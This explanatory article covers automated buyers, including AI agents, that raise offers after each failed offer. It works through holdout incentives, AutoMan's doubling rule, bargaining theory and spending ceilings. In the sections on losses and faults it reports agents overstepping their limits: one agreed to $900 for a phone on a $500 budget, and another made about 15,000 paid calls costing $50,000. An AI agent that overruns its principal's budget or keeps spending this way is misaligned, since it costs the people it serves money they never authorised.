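# Automated buyers that raise their offers after failure: runaway prices, exploitation and spending limits

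## How automated buyers come to raise their offers

An automated buyer is a program that makes offers or bids with money belonging to a person or firm, called the principal. It may be a fixed rule a few lines long, or an agent built on a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) that searches, writes messages and pays. The counterparty is whoever can accept or refuse the offer, such as a worker, a driver, a seller, an auction house or another program. Many automated buyers respond to a failed offer by raising it repeatedly until a counterparty accepts or the price reaches a limit.

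Suppose a firm needs a parcel delivered across town this afternoon, and the delivery is worth $100 to it. Its program offers couriers $20 for the job. Nobody accepts within ten minutes, so the program raises the offer to $40, and after ten more minutes without a response, to $80. The escalation rule sets the next, higher offer after each failure. Here it doubles the offer, so the growth factor, k, is 2, and the offer after n failures is $20 × 2ⁿ. The firm has also set a ceiling of $100, the most the program may offer for one purchase. If the $80 offer fails too, the next offer would be $160, which is above the ceiling, so the program stops and the parcel isn't delivered.

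Whether a courier takes the $20 depends first on her reservation price, the lowest payment she would accept if no better offer could follow. A buyer's reservation price is the most it would pay, which for the firm is $100. A courier with a reservation price of $35 turns down $20 and takes $40. But better offers do follow here, and a courier who has watched the program for a week knows it. A courier who would otherwise accept $20 but refuses it because she expects $40 is holding out.

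### The case for raising offers

The firm does not know the going price, so any fixed offer may be too low to attract a courier or higher than the courier would have accepted. The firm has a good reason to start with a low offer and raise it if no courier accepts, because a failed offer delays the parcel by ten minutes, whereas the firm cannot recover money it overpays.

Each refusal also narrows the range of possible prices. If couriers refuse only what they cannot afford to accept, and no one takes a job at $40, then everyone looking at it wants more than $40. Refusals are better evidence than the prices couriers would quote if the firm asked them. A courier risks nothing by quoting $90, but if she turns down $40 she may lose the job to a rival.

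Raising the offer also changes who is available. At $20, only couriers with nothing else to do may accept, while $80 may also attract someone who would have to drop another errand or had not planned to work that day. Surge pricing in ride-hailing relies largely on this effect. Because the offer starts low and rises, it reaches the lowest reservation price first, so the job goes to the courier who gives up least by doing it.

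Raising an offer after each refusal can earn a firm more than making a single fixed offer. Take a single courier whose reservation price is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, and ignore the cost of waiting. The best fixed offer is $50, which succeeds half the time and leaves the firm $50 better off when it does, an average gain of $25 per job. The doubling rule buys at $20 from a fifth of such couriers, at $40 from another fifth and at $80 from two fifths, so the average gain is $36 and the parcel is delivered in 80% of cases. These figures are for couriers who take the first offer that covers their reservation price. The last row of the table is instead for a courier who knows the rule, knows that $80 is the last step and has no rival.

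| Buying rule | Courier's behaviour | Jobs delivered | Average price paid | Average gain per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed offer of $50 | Accepts if it covers the reservation price | 50% | $50 | $25 |
| $20, $40, $80 | Takes the first offer that covers the reservation price | 80% | $55 | $36 |
| $20, $40, $80 | Holds out for the last step | 80% | $80 | $16 |

Simulated bargaining between language models gives some support to the idea that repeated offers are a form of search. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand bargained over a supply contract with a seller who lacked it. The most capable models took more rounds than the least capable, 3.25 against 2.75 on average, and secured 98.9% of the possible joint gain against 91.0%. The stronger models seem to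 have used rejected proposals to find better contracts, while the weaker ones settled early for rough ones. Across all models, deals took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. When delay reduces a deal's value, the extra rounds used up between 21% and 34% of the attainable gain. Both sides made counteroffers, so the result supports repeated offers in general but provides little evidence about doubling.

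### Refusals that look alike

The last row of the table shows the method's weakness. A courier may ignore a $20 offer because they need $35 to avoid losing money on the trip, or because they expect $40, even though they would have accepted $15. The program logs the same event in both cases, and both couriers collect the raise. The higher offer works as intended for the courier who needs $35, but it also rewards the one who would have accepted $15 for refusing.

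Accepting $20 leaves the courier $5 above his reservation price, while accepting $40 would leave him $25 above it. If he thinks the job has better than a one-in-five chance of still being open at the next step, he does better on average by waiting. Competition from other couriers lowers that chance, but a courier alone in a quiet suburb at two in the afternoon faces very little.

When every courier holds out, the $20, $40, $80 sequence amounts to a flat offer of $80 that arrives twenty minutes later. The firm's average gain drops to $16, well below what a fixed $50 offer would have earned if couriers had believed it was final. But on the same assumptions, doubling beats the fixed $50 as long as fewer than 55% of couriers hold out. The better choice in a particular market therefore depends on how many of the couriers who refuse could have afforded to accept.

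One success may be enough to teach a customer to ask again after a refusal. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) described a retired man in Houston, Bob Lindsey, who asked a shop to match its later sale price on shirts he had already bought. The shop refused. Muse, the personal AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026, then suggested wording to request a one-time courtesy exception. Lindsey sent it and received $54.11. In this case the shop was the one paying, and its first refusal began a negotiation.

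In the standard bargaining model, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides alternate offers and the more patient one gets the larger share. An automated buyer that raises its offer after every silence acts like an impatient buyer, whatever its principal's real deadline. In simulations by Liang and Xu, the patience levels announced to both agents accounted for 90% of the variation that the design could explain in how they split the gain. A principal can set its agent's patience level in the instructions, independently of what delay costs the firm, but the most profitable level differed by role and by model.

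### Where such loops run

Most of these loops are older than language models and work without them. Ride-hailing companies raise fares where requests outnumber available drivers, and delivery platforms can add pay to orders that couriers keep declining. In crowd work, where people do small online tasks for small sums, a research system called AutoMan raises the reward for tasks that nobody completes in time. Advertisers' bidding programs raise their bids when a campaign wins too few auctions to spend its budget.

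Companies now use software to bargain with suppliers too small to justify a human buyer's time. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum for minor contracts across thousands of suppliers, and they list Boeing and BP among the customers of similar services. Their references for these deployments are mostly the vendors' own websites, which are decent evidence that the products are in use but aren't reliable on how well they bargain.

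### How far AI agents already buy

Agents that shop for consumers became common only in the second half of 2026. When Meta released Muse on September 8, it told users that the agent can fill out forms and "negotiate on their behalf" (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created a Muse agent in the first month and a half, according to Meta figures cited by NPR. Many agents pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. About 200 agents were on Link in mid-October, up from about 70 in September (Konrad, 2026, *Data*). In November, OpenAI introduced a wallet that lets agents complete a payment within limits the customer sets (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*).

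AI agents still spend little. Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from them between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to *New York Times* figures cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same period a year earlier.

Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page of live data from a fraud-prevention company, put agent orders across the company's network of merchants at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. The multiple is so large mainly because agents bought little in 2025. The average agent order was $218, against $98 for purchases that people made directly, and 4% of agent orders exceeded $1,000. Muse placed 53% of the agent orders in the week before Cyber Monday.

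Very little of this is bargaining. In the same week, 80% of agent orders on Forter's network went through shops' ordinary web pages, where the agent fills a cart and pays as a person would. The price on such a page is normally fixed, so there is no offer to raise. Meta also says that Muse checks with its user before making a purchase. Agents still have difficulty choosing the right product. Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

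Language-model agents can already make an offer, have it refused and make a new one with real money. Besides advising on the shirts, Lindsey's agent telephoned companies to cancel one of his subscriptions and bargain down another. NPR reports that this saves him about $500 a year. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents acting for 69 employees closed 186 sales of personal belongings, worth just over $4,000, without consulting anyone during the negotiations. The consumer figures don't show that many agents do this yet, and the larger risk is probably in procurement and in older rule-based systems.

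### Three different losses

People who worry about an automated buyer that raises its offers may be thinking of any of three losses, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the others.

The buyer can pay too much for one purchase. If a courier who would have come for $25 gets $40, the firm overpays by $15. A more serious failure is for the program to ignore its limit altogether. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarizing simulations by Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for a smartphone on a $500 budget. The models that often broke their budgets in those simulations were weak and now outdated, such as GPT-3.5. More capable models seem to make such mistakes much less often. In negotiations run by Liang and Xu, the least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, and the most capable in none. A person or firm whose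 agent overpays may struggle to recover the money. According to Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, it is unsettled what happens under American rules on electronic transfers when an agent violates a consumer's instructions. The bank Wells Fargo now holds customers solely responsible for whatever an agent does with their login.

The buyer can also overpay on every later purchase, because couriers who used to take $20 have learned to wait for $80. Each payment looks acceptable because it is below the ceiling and the delivery is still worth $20 more to the firm than it costs, but over a thousand deliveries the extra $60 adds up to $60,000. A ceiling limits this loss but doesn't prevent it, and if couriers work out where the ceiling is, they will wait for the last step below it. It is also unclear whether a more capable model would help. Each of Liang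 and Xu's negotiations concerned a single contract, so they can't show what suppliers would do at the fiftieth sale after watching the buyer give way at the first forty-nine.

Finally, the buyer can spend money on retries that cannot succeed. If the firm typed the wrong postcode, the job might appear only to couriers in another city. The program then offers $20, $40 and $80 to people who could not do the work at any of those prices. No courier is paid, but the firm loses the afternoon and may owe a fee for each posting, and a language-model agent adds computing charges each round. If someone corrects the postcode after the second failure but leaves the program running, the first courier able to do the job sees it at $80.

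## Finding out why an offer failed

Raising the offer could not have helped the firm with the mistyped postcode. Low pay is one of six common reasons an offer fails, and the only one that calls for more money. AutoMan, the crowd-work system, does not distinguish between these causes. A firm can run a cheap test to find the cause before it raises the offer.

| Cause of the failure | Effect of a higher offer | Cheap test before raising |
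|---|---|---|
| The price is too low | Cures it | Ask people who refused what put them off |
| Nobody suitable saw the offer | Little or none | Repost the offer unchanged |
| The time allowed is too short | Makes up for the inconvenience, if the work can be done in time at all | Lengthen the deadline and keep the price |
| The task is unclear or impossible | None, or attracts people who then fail | Ask people who refused, or have a colleague follow the instructions |
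| A technical fault blocked the offer | None | Read the tool's error message |
| Counterparties are holding out | Rewards them | Make the same offer to suppliers who have not seen the buyer's earlier raises |

### Faults and unclear tasks

The program should check the error message first, because doing so is quick and doesn't take up a courier's time. A declined card, an unrecognized address and an expired login each prevent a purchase without anyone having refused the offer. If the program treats every failed purchase as a refusal, it will raise its offer after each of these errors. Advertisers' bidding programs can make the same mistake during an outage, raising their bids because they are winning no auctions. It is safer for the program to raise its offer only after confirming that the offer went out and that people declined it or let it lapse. After any other result, the program should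 stop and alert someone.

An agent that misreads a fault can run up a large bill even if no price rises. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) and *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) both describe a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, Mandiant. A financial-services company was using an AI agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounting ledger. The agent reached a corrupted null value, meaning a damaged entry in a field with no data, and its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, and each attempt set off more paid requests to other software. With no attacker involved, it made over 15,000 of these requests in under an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

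The average request cost a little over $3. The agent mistook a fault for something that another attempt might fix. It was not bidding for anything, so the case is not an example of rising offers, but a buyer that reads faults as refusals makes the same error and also raises the price each time. Churchill, whose account is second-hand, argues that the agent should have stopped at the first error it could not resolve, and that a hard limit (one that blocks spending instead of reporting it) would have contained the damage.

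Unclear and impossible tasks often produce no error message. The wrong postcode was a valid one, so the software did not flag it, but any courier who opened the job could have pointed out the problem. When couriers decline a job, the firm can ask them to pick a reason, such as the pay, the timing, the instructions or the job itself. It should trust complaints about pay the least, because they may lead to a higher offer. A courier gains nothing by falsely reporting that an address does not exist.

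### Reposting and trying other suppliers

Reposting the $20 offer unchanged gives couriers who were offline or busy a chance to see it. If one accepts, the firm avoids raising its offer. If nobody does, the firm has lost ten minutes, but it has not taught anyone that refusing brings more money. Reposting at a different hour is a better test of whether people saw the offer, because different couriers are likely to be working. On platforms that show how many people opened a listing, the firm may not need to repost. Forty views and no acceptances would suggest that the offer failed for some reason other than couriers not seeing it.

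Reposting the same offer does little to reveal whether couriers are holding out, since those who expect $40 will turn down $20 again. The firm can instead offer $20 to couriers on another platform, who have no history with it and little reason to expect a raise. If they also refuse, holding out becomes a less likely explanation for the first group's refusals. If they accept, the first group may have been holding out, or the second group may live nearer or have less other work. One comparison can't show which explanation is right, but the firm still gets its parcel delivered for $20.

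### What pay and time change in crowd work

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2009 that higher pay led workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work website, to complete more tasks but not to do them any better. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, cite this result and several like it, but their own experiment on the site found that extra pay could improve the quality of work. They paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. After accepting the job, some workers learned that everyone in their group would receive a further $1. These workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those who got only the 50 cents. Others could earn the $1 only by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that their fellow workers had found. This conditional bonus produced the same improvement and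 cost less because not everyone earned it.

Fear of rejection may explain why the unconditional one-dollar bonus worked. Buyers on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for poor work, so a worker who stands to earn more also has more to lose. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed payment to anyone who found a single mistake, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes. Ho and colleagues suggest that Mason and Watts got a different result because the instructions in that experiment may already have given workers an idea of what work would be accepted.

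The proofreaders accepted the job before they heard about the dollar bonus, so the experiment can't show whether more money would have persuaded people who turned it down. It is more useful to a buyer whose worker accepted the job but did it badly. Across four kinds of task, Ho and colleagues found that bonuses for good work helped only where workers who spent longer also did better, so paying more for quality is a waste if extra effort doesn't improve the result.

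Buyers on Mechanical Turk decide how long a worker has to finish a task after accepting it, and the limits they set are often arbitrary. In *Running Out of Time*, Yin, Suri and Gray (2018) say they had heard that many buyers double or triple their own estimate or leave the limit at the default of one hour. A worker who runs out of time isn't paid and may be unable to take the task again. Yin and colleagues ran two experiments in which workers marked customer reviews of car products as positive or negative, which took about 30 seconds per review.

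In the first experiment they paid 5 cents a review and offered each worker up to 100 reviews. They randomly gave each of the 1,999 workers who signed up either one minute, one hour or one day to complete each review. Of these workers, 1,379 took at least one review, and this share did not differ significantly between the time limits. Workers with a day accepted about 3% more reviews than workers with a minute, and were no less accurate. The group with a day finished its first 10,000 reviews in 2.9 hours, compared with 3.1 hours for the group with a minute.

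The second experiment also varied the price, and 1,079 workers completed at least one review. At 4 cents a review, workers with a one-minute limit completed 65 on average, and workers with a day completed 75. At 5 cents with the one-minute limit, the average was 73. Individual workers varied widely, so Yin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the results. They estimated that an extra cent brought 5.8 more reviews per worker and the longer limit brought 7.0. At 4 cents a review, the extra time was worth about 1.2 cents, or a 30% raise. Workers who spent more than 30 hours a week on the site valued the flexibility at $2.37 an hour, while those who spent less than ten hours showed no measurable preference.

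A buyer that is not in a hurry can therefore get some of the effect of a raise by allowing more time. Yin and colleagues advise against using this to cut pay, because the people who depend most on the site would have to work harder to make up the loss. Longer deadlines increased how much each worker did but not how many took part, so the results don't show that more time would get someone to accept an offer that everyone has refused. But even the shortest limit they tested was about twice as long as the task required. A longer deadline should matter much more when the original one makes the job impossible, such as when a courier has twenty minutes for a forty-minute drive.

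### A worked example with invented numbers

When several causes remain possible, the firm can use Bayes' rule to work out how much each failed test should change its opinion. It starts with a probability for each cause, called a prior, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the chance of seeing the test result if that cause is the true one. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

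The numbers in this example are invented. Nobody has taken the firm's $20 job, and the firm considers four explanations. It gives a 40% probability that the price is too low, 30% that nobody suitable saw the offer, 20% that the job is impossible (which includes short deadlines and technical faults), and 10% that workers are holding out for a higher offer. It first reposts the job unchanged. The repost has a 30% chance of failing if nobody suitable saw the original offer, and is certain to fail under the other three explanations. If it fails, the firm multiplies the probability of each explanation by the chance of failure under that explanation. This gives 0.40, 0.09, 0.20 and 0.10, which add up to 0.79. The probability that the price is too low becomes 0.40 ÷ 0.79, or 51%.

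The firm now raises the offer by 50%, to $30, and this fails too.

| Cause | Prior | Chance that the repost fails | Probability after the repost fails | Chance that the $30 offer fails | Probability after the $30 offer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price too low | 40% | 1 | 51% | 0.3 | 27% |
| Nobody suitable saw it | 30% | 0.3 | 11% | 0.3 | 6% |
| Impossible | 20% | 1 | 25% | 1 | 46% |
| Holding out | 10% | 1 | 13% | 0.9 | 21% |

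After the repost fails, low pay is the most likely explanation, so a raise makes sense. If the raise also fails, the job is more likely to be impossible than underpaid. Suppose the firm then raises the offer by 50%, to $45, and the same likelihoods apply. If that fails too, the probability that the price is too low falls to 11%, and the probability that the job is impossible rises to 62%. Each failed raise is evidence that price isn't the cause, but under a doubling rule each failure leads to a larger raise than the last.

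The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the raise. Suppose the firm had raised its offer from $20 to $21, and that the new offer would fail 95% of the time even if a low price was the problem. With the other likelihoods unchanged, the probability that a low price was the problem would be 55% after the failure, slightly higher than before. A buyer that raises its offer in tiny steps can be refused many times and learn very little from the refusals.

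After the failed $30 offer, the firm would do better to inspect the job than to raise its offer again. Suppose a colleague checks the address and instructions and finds nothing wrong. If such a check catches nine out of ten impossible jobs, the probability that this job is impossible falls from 46% to 8%. A low price is again the most likely cause, at 47%, followed by couriers holding out for more, at 35%. The firm could reasonably try a higher offer now, although it might first offer the job at $20 to couriers who have not seen the earlier raises.

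A raise can succeed even when the original price was high enough. If the firm had raised its offer to $30 without reposting the job at $20 first, it would have found a courier half the time. But in 44% of those cases the courier would have taken the job at $20, and either had not seen the first offer or was waiting for a higher one. If the firm reposts first and raises only if that fails, that share drops to 21%. The average overpayment across all jobs falls from $2.20 to 73 cents, but jobs that the repost does not fill are delayed by ten minutes.

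A firm that buys often can replace the invented numbers with estimates from its own records. If it reposts a random sample of failed offers unchanged and raises the rest, the difference in acceptance rates shows how much raising the offer helps. If it also records which failures were caused by faults or wrong addresses, it can estimate the prior probability that a failed job was impossible at any price.

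## Choosing the first offer, the size of each raise and the stopping price

When the tests suggest that pay is too low, the firm must decide how much more to offer, how often to raise the offer and when to give up. AutoMan's rule is a good place to begin because its designers published the code and the reasoning behind it. *AUTOMAN* (Barowy, Curtsinger and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that lets a computer program put multiple-choice questions to workers on Mechanical Turk. The programmer supplies the question and a budget, and AutoMan decides what to pay.

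### How AutoMan raises pay

AutoMan bases its first offer on working time. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, a 30-second question pays 6 cents. The system posts several copies of the question for different workers and leaves them up for 50 minutes, 100 times the working time. If a copy expires unanswered, AutoMan reposts it with double the pay, working time and posting time. It stops when enough workers agree on an answer, or when the budget can't cover the answers it still needs.

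In one recorded run, AutoMan had a budget of $8 and asked which of five cartoon characters did not belong with the others. It offered 6 cents per answer, and three workers answered within three minutes. Two chose SpongeBob SquarePants and one chose Kermit the Frog, so AutoMan posted three more copies of the question and now needed five matching answers out of six. Two workers answered, but the last copy expired 51 minutes into the run. AutoMan replaced it with an offer of 12 cents for 60 seconds of work, and someone took it about 19 minutes later. The run cost 36 cents, with four answers paid at 6 cents, one at 12 cents, and nothing paid for the Kermit answer.

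The last worker may have come for the extra pay or the extra time, or may have logged on only after the first 51 minutes. Because AutoMan doubles pay and time together, a worker who uses all the time allowed still earns $7.25 an hour, and only one who finishes early earns a higher rate.

The published code limits the total budget but not any single payment. If nobody had taken the sixth copy, the remaining $7.70 would have allowed seven doublings, up to an offer of $7.68 for a 30-second question. AutoMan would have needed more than four days to reach that offer, because the posting time doubles too.

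AutoMan can also buy speed without raising the pay for each answer. If the programmer says an hour of waiting costs $50, the system posts more copies of the task at once and cancels any it doesn't need. Two runs with this setting took 68 and 168 seconds, while runs with the default took one to three hours. The programmer may pay for some unnecessary answers, but workers don't see a rising price.

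### AutoMan's limit on the growth factor

Barowy and colleagues wanted pay to rise quickly, but not so quickly that workers would wait for the next raise. If the current offer is R and each raise multiplies it by k, the offer after i rounds will be kⁱR. The chance that the job is still open by then is at most pⁱ, where p, the survival probability, is the chance that a job refused now will still be open in the next round. Waiting i rounds is therefore worth at most (pk)ⁱR on average, which is no more than R if k is no larger than 1/p. With no information about p, Barowy and colleagues assumed one half, which gives k = 2. A worker who passes up 6 cents then has an even chance of 12 cents, which is worth 6 cents on average.

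They planned to estimate p from AutoMan's records later, but the formula they printed appears to count the wrong event. It divides the number of times workers accepted a task by the number of times AutoMan offered it, which gives the acceptance rate. The survival probability p should be the share of offers that nobody accepted. If workers accept a job once in every ten postings, p is about 0.9 and k should be no more than 1.11, but the printed formula gives 0.1 and would allow k = 10. The formula therefore allows the largest raises when a worker who waits is least likely to lose the task to someone else. The error did not affect the system they described, which always doubled its offer. *Automan*, a 2016 version of the paper in *Communications of the ACM*, counts the tasks that timed out instead, and recommends guessing p too high when unsure.

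The corrected estimate is still an average over many postings, so it is too low for a courier with no rivals nearby. The rule itself can also make the estimate out of date. If workers learn to wait for higher offers, more jobs remain unfilled after each round and p rises, so a growth factor that was once low enough becomes too high.

### What changes when the work has a cost

AutoMan's limit compares one payment with another and leaves out what the worker gives up by doing the job. Neither version of the paper makes the correction that follows, which extends their calculation. Let c be the worker's reservation price. Accepting now leaves her R − c better off. If she waits one round, she has a probability p of ending up kR − c better off. She does at least as well by accepting now if

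R − c ≥ p(kR − c), which means k ≤ (R − c(1 − p)) / (pR).

When the worker's reservation price is zero, this limit equals AutoMan's 1/p. If her reservation price is $6, the offer is $10 and p is 0.5, the limit falls from 2 to 1.4. If the buyer doubles the offer instead, she can gain $4 by accepting now or wait for an even chance of gaining $14, which is worth $7 on average. AutoMan's limit is too high here because it counts the pay she would lose if she lost the job by waiting, but not the work she would be spared. When the offer only equals her reservation price, she gains nothing by accepting, so the limit is 1 and any raise rewards waiting.

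With AutoMan's settings, k = 2 and p = 0.5, every worker with a reservation price above zero does better by waiting. The 2016 paper states that workers have no incentive to wait even if they know the pricing rule, but this is true only for workers whose reservation price is zero.

By the same inequality, the workers who will wait are those whose reservation price is more than (1 − pk)/(1 − p) times the current offer.

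| Growth factor | Raises needed to get from $20 to at least $80 | Most the buyer can overshoot the lowest acceptable price | Who waits if p = 0.5 | Who waits if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | Everyone | Everyone |
| 1.5 | 4 | 50% | Workers whose reservation price is over 50% of the offer | Everyone |
| 1.25 | 7 | 25% | Over 75% of the offer | Everyone |
| 1.1 | 15 | 10% | Over 90% of the offer | Over 60% of the offer |

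The figures in the overshoot column apply if workers take the first offer that covers their reservation price. In that case, a buyer that doubles its offer each time never pays more than twice the necessary amount, as Barowy, Berger and McGregor pointed out in an earlier version of the paper. Smaller raises reduce both the overshoot and the number of workers who wait, but take more rounds.

Shorter rounds don't solve this. If a job has a 50% chance of lasting ten more minutes, it has about a 93% chance of lasting one more minute. AutoMan's limit is then a factor of 2 every ten minutes or about 1.07 every minute, which is the same rate of increase. Raising the offer every minute lets the buyer stop closer to the market price, but it doesn't make waiting less attractive. The appeal of waiting depends on how fast the offer rises compared with how fast the job is likely to disappear.

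Barowy and colleagues thought it infeasible for workers to game AutoMan into paying a very high price. They argued that some workers will take the job once the pay is acceptable to them, so forcing many more doublings would require collusion on a huge scale. This argument is reasonable for Mechanical Turk, where workers are numerous and can't see what the program will do next. It is weaker in a single town, where couriers can organize a refusal. A worker can also wait for one more raise without anyone's cooperation, and under a doubling rule that raise doubles the buyer's cost. The 2016 evaluation measured accuracy, speed and cost, not how many workers waited.

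### Why sellers doubt a final offer

The firm could avoid the problem by making a single offer and never raising it, if couriers believed it would never rise. Commitment is the ability to make a final offer and have the other side believe it is final. Economists first studied the lack of commitment by sellers. In 1972 Ronald Coase argued that the only producer of a durable good might be unable to charge more than a competitive price, because customers would wait, expecting the price to fall.

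Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985; journal version 1986), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, illustrate this with a man selling mineral water at the spring. Pumping costs him nothing and he can change his price at will. He would like to charge thirsty customers a lot and then lower the price for everyone else. But customers know he will soon want to sell to the people who value the water least, so they wait until the price is near that level. The paper proves that if customers respond only to the current price and not to earlier ones, the opening price falls toward zero or the lowest valuation as the time between offers shrinks.

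In one of their examples, half the customers value the product at $3 and half at $1. A dollar gained one round later is worth $0.50 today, a discount factor of 0.5. The seller opens at $2 and then drops to $1. A customer who values the product at $3 gains $1 by buying now or $2 by buying a round later, which is also worth $1 today. From each pair of customers, one of each type, the seller earns $2.50 in today's value, compared with $3 if he could keep the price at $3.

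Gul and colleagues also show that the same mathematics applies to one seller bargaining with one buyer whose valuation is private. With the roles reversed, it describes a buyer that keeps raising its offer to a seller whose minimum price is private. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) surveys this research and traces much of it to a 1985 paper by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Jean Tirole. The central condition is that each offer leaves some type of counterparty indifferent between accepting it and waiting for the next one.

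For example, suppose a firm needs a part that is worth $100 to it and that only one supplier makes. The part has a 70% chance of costing the supplier $20 and a 30% chance of costing it $60. The supplier will accept any offer that covers its cost if it believes no better one will follow. A final offer of $20 then succeeds 70% of the time and gains the firm $80 when it does, an average of $56. A final offer of $60 always succeeds but gains only $40, so the firm should offer $20 and walk away if the supplier refuses.

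But after a refusal, the firm would know that the part costs $60 to make, and that offering $60 would still gain it $40. Ausubel and colleagues describe commitment as walking away from known gains from trade. If the supplier doubts that the firm will walk away, it will refuse $20 even when the part costs only $20, because it expects an offer of $60 in the next round.

Call the discount factor δ. For the low-cost supplier, waiting for $60 is worth 40δ, so the firm's first offer has to be 20 + 40δ. The firm's average gain is

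0.7 × (80 − 40δ) + 0.3 × 40δ = 56 − 16δ.

| Situation | First offer | Second offer | Firm's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier believes the first offer is final | $20 | None | $56 |
| No commitment, δ = 0.5 | $40 | $60 | $48 |
| No commitment, δ = 0.9 | $56 | $60 | $41.60 |
| No commitment, almost no delay between offers | Almost $60 | $60 | Just over $40 |

Retrying faster makes the firm worse off. If a day's delay takes 10% off the value of the deal, a firm that makes one offer a day has a discount factor of 0.9 per round. If it makes one every hour, the discount factor is about 0.996 and its average gain falls to $40.07. Having to write a new email for each offer slows a person down anyway, but a program that can retry every second has to be set to wait.

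The loss can be much larger when the range of possible prices is wider. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) considers a seller with 200 rounds to make a sale and a discount factor of 0.99. If the seller cannot commit to its prices, it opens at 0.115 instead of 0.5 and earns 0.058 instead of 0.25.

These results assume perfectly rational bargainers, and they have exceptions. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) notes that the seller's profit collapses when every possible customer values the product at more than it costs. If some customers value it at no more than its cost, a seller with a reputation for firmness can sometimes earn almost as much as with full commitment. The equivalent for a buyer is a market where some sellers' costs are so high that the buyer really would walk away. But the economist KyungMin Kim found that when even the firm type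 of seller chooses its prices rationally, reputation helps only if customers already think the seller is likely enough to be firm. *Sequentially Optimal Pricing under Informational Robustness* (2022) finds that the prediction also becomes much less precise when the waiting side is still learning what the product is worth to it. A courier who doesn't yet know how long a route takes may be in that position.

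A deadline makes only the last offer final. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014) recounts Jeremy Bulow's 1982 proof that a seller with a limited number of rounds charges less than the single-offer price in every round before the last. The earlier prices have to be lower because buyers can wait for a later offer.

A good alternative is often a better way to convince suppliers that the firm won't raise its offer. Suppose another company sells an equivalent part for a fixed $50. If the first supplier turns down $20, the firm gains $50 by buying elsewhere but only $40 by raising its offer to $60. A low-cost supplier therefore has no raise to wait for, and the firm's average gain, ignoring delay, is 0.7 × $80 + 0.3 × $50 = $71. A program can also follow a stopping rule more strictly than a person, but that helps only if suppliers know about the rule and no employee later restarts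 the bidding at a higher price.

### How rival sellers limit the price

In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until a buyer accepts it. A buyer who raises an offer until a seller accepts is running the same auction in reverse. The survival probability then depends on when rival sellers decide to accept.

A standard example has n sellers, each of whom knows only their own cost. The costs are equally likely to lie anywhere from $0 to $100. The buyer raises its offer in tiny steps up to a ceiling of $100, and waiting costs nobody anything. A seller with cost c then does best to accept at

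c + (100 − c)/n.

A seller accepts when the offer reaches the average cost of its lowest-cost rival, assuming that all rivals have higher costs than its own. A seller with a cost of $20 accepts at $60 if there are two sellers and at $28 if there are ten. A lone seller waits for the full $100.

The two-seller case is easy to check. If the rival follows the formula, he never accepts below $50, so a seller with a cost of $20 who accepts at $50 is certain to get the job and gain $30. If she waits for $60, she has an 80% chance of gaining $40, which is worth $32 on average. If she waits for $70, she has a 60% chance of gaining $50, which is worth $30 on average, so $60 is her best stopping price.

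The buyer's choice of ceiling matters most when there are few sellers. The following figures assume that the job is worth $100 to the buyer, and that sellers know the ceiling and believe the buyer won't exceed it.

| Sellers | Price accepted by a seller with a cost of $20, ceiling $100 | Same, ceiling $50 | Buyer's average gain, ceiling $100 | Buyer's average gain, ceiling $50 | Jobs that fail, ceiling $50 |
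|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $50 | $0 | $25 | 50% |
| 2 | $60 | $44 | $33 | $42 | 25% |
| 5 | $36 | $34 | $67 | $67 | 3% |
| 10 | $28 | $28 | $82 | $82 | 0.1% |

With one seller, the lower ceiling is equivalent to a fixed offer of $50, which works only if the buyer can commit to it. With ten sellers, competition keeps the price down, so the ceiling makes almost no difference. Ausubel and colleagues report a similar pattern in markets with equal numbers of buyers and sellers. The amount by which traders misstate what they would accept falls in inverse proportion to the number on each side, and the value lost in missed deals falls in inverse proportion to the square of that number.

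A buyer should count only sellers who could do this job today and who decide independently of each other. A suburb may have forty registered couriers but only two on the road. If those two work for the same company, the buyer is effectively dealing with one seller.

A ceiling that loses some worthwhile deals may still be reasonable. As Ausubel and colleagues explain, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side knows the other's valuation and a deal might or might not be worthwhile, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can complete every worthwhile deal. If one buyer's value and one seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best possible procedure lets them trade only when the value exceeds the cost by more than $25, and it captures 84% of the available gains.

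### Raising pay as a deadline approaches

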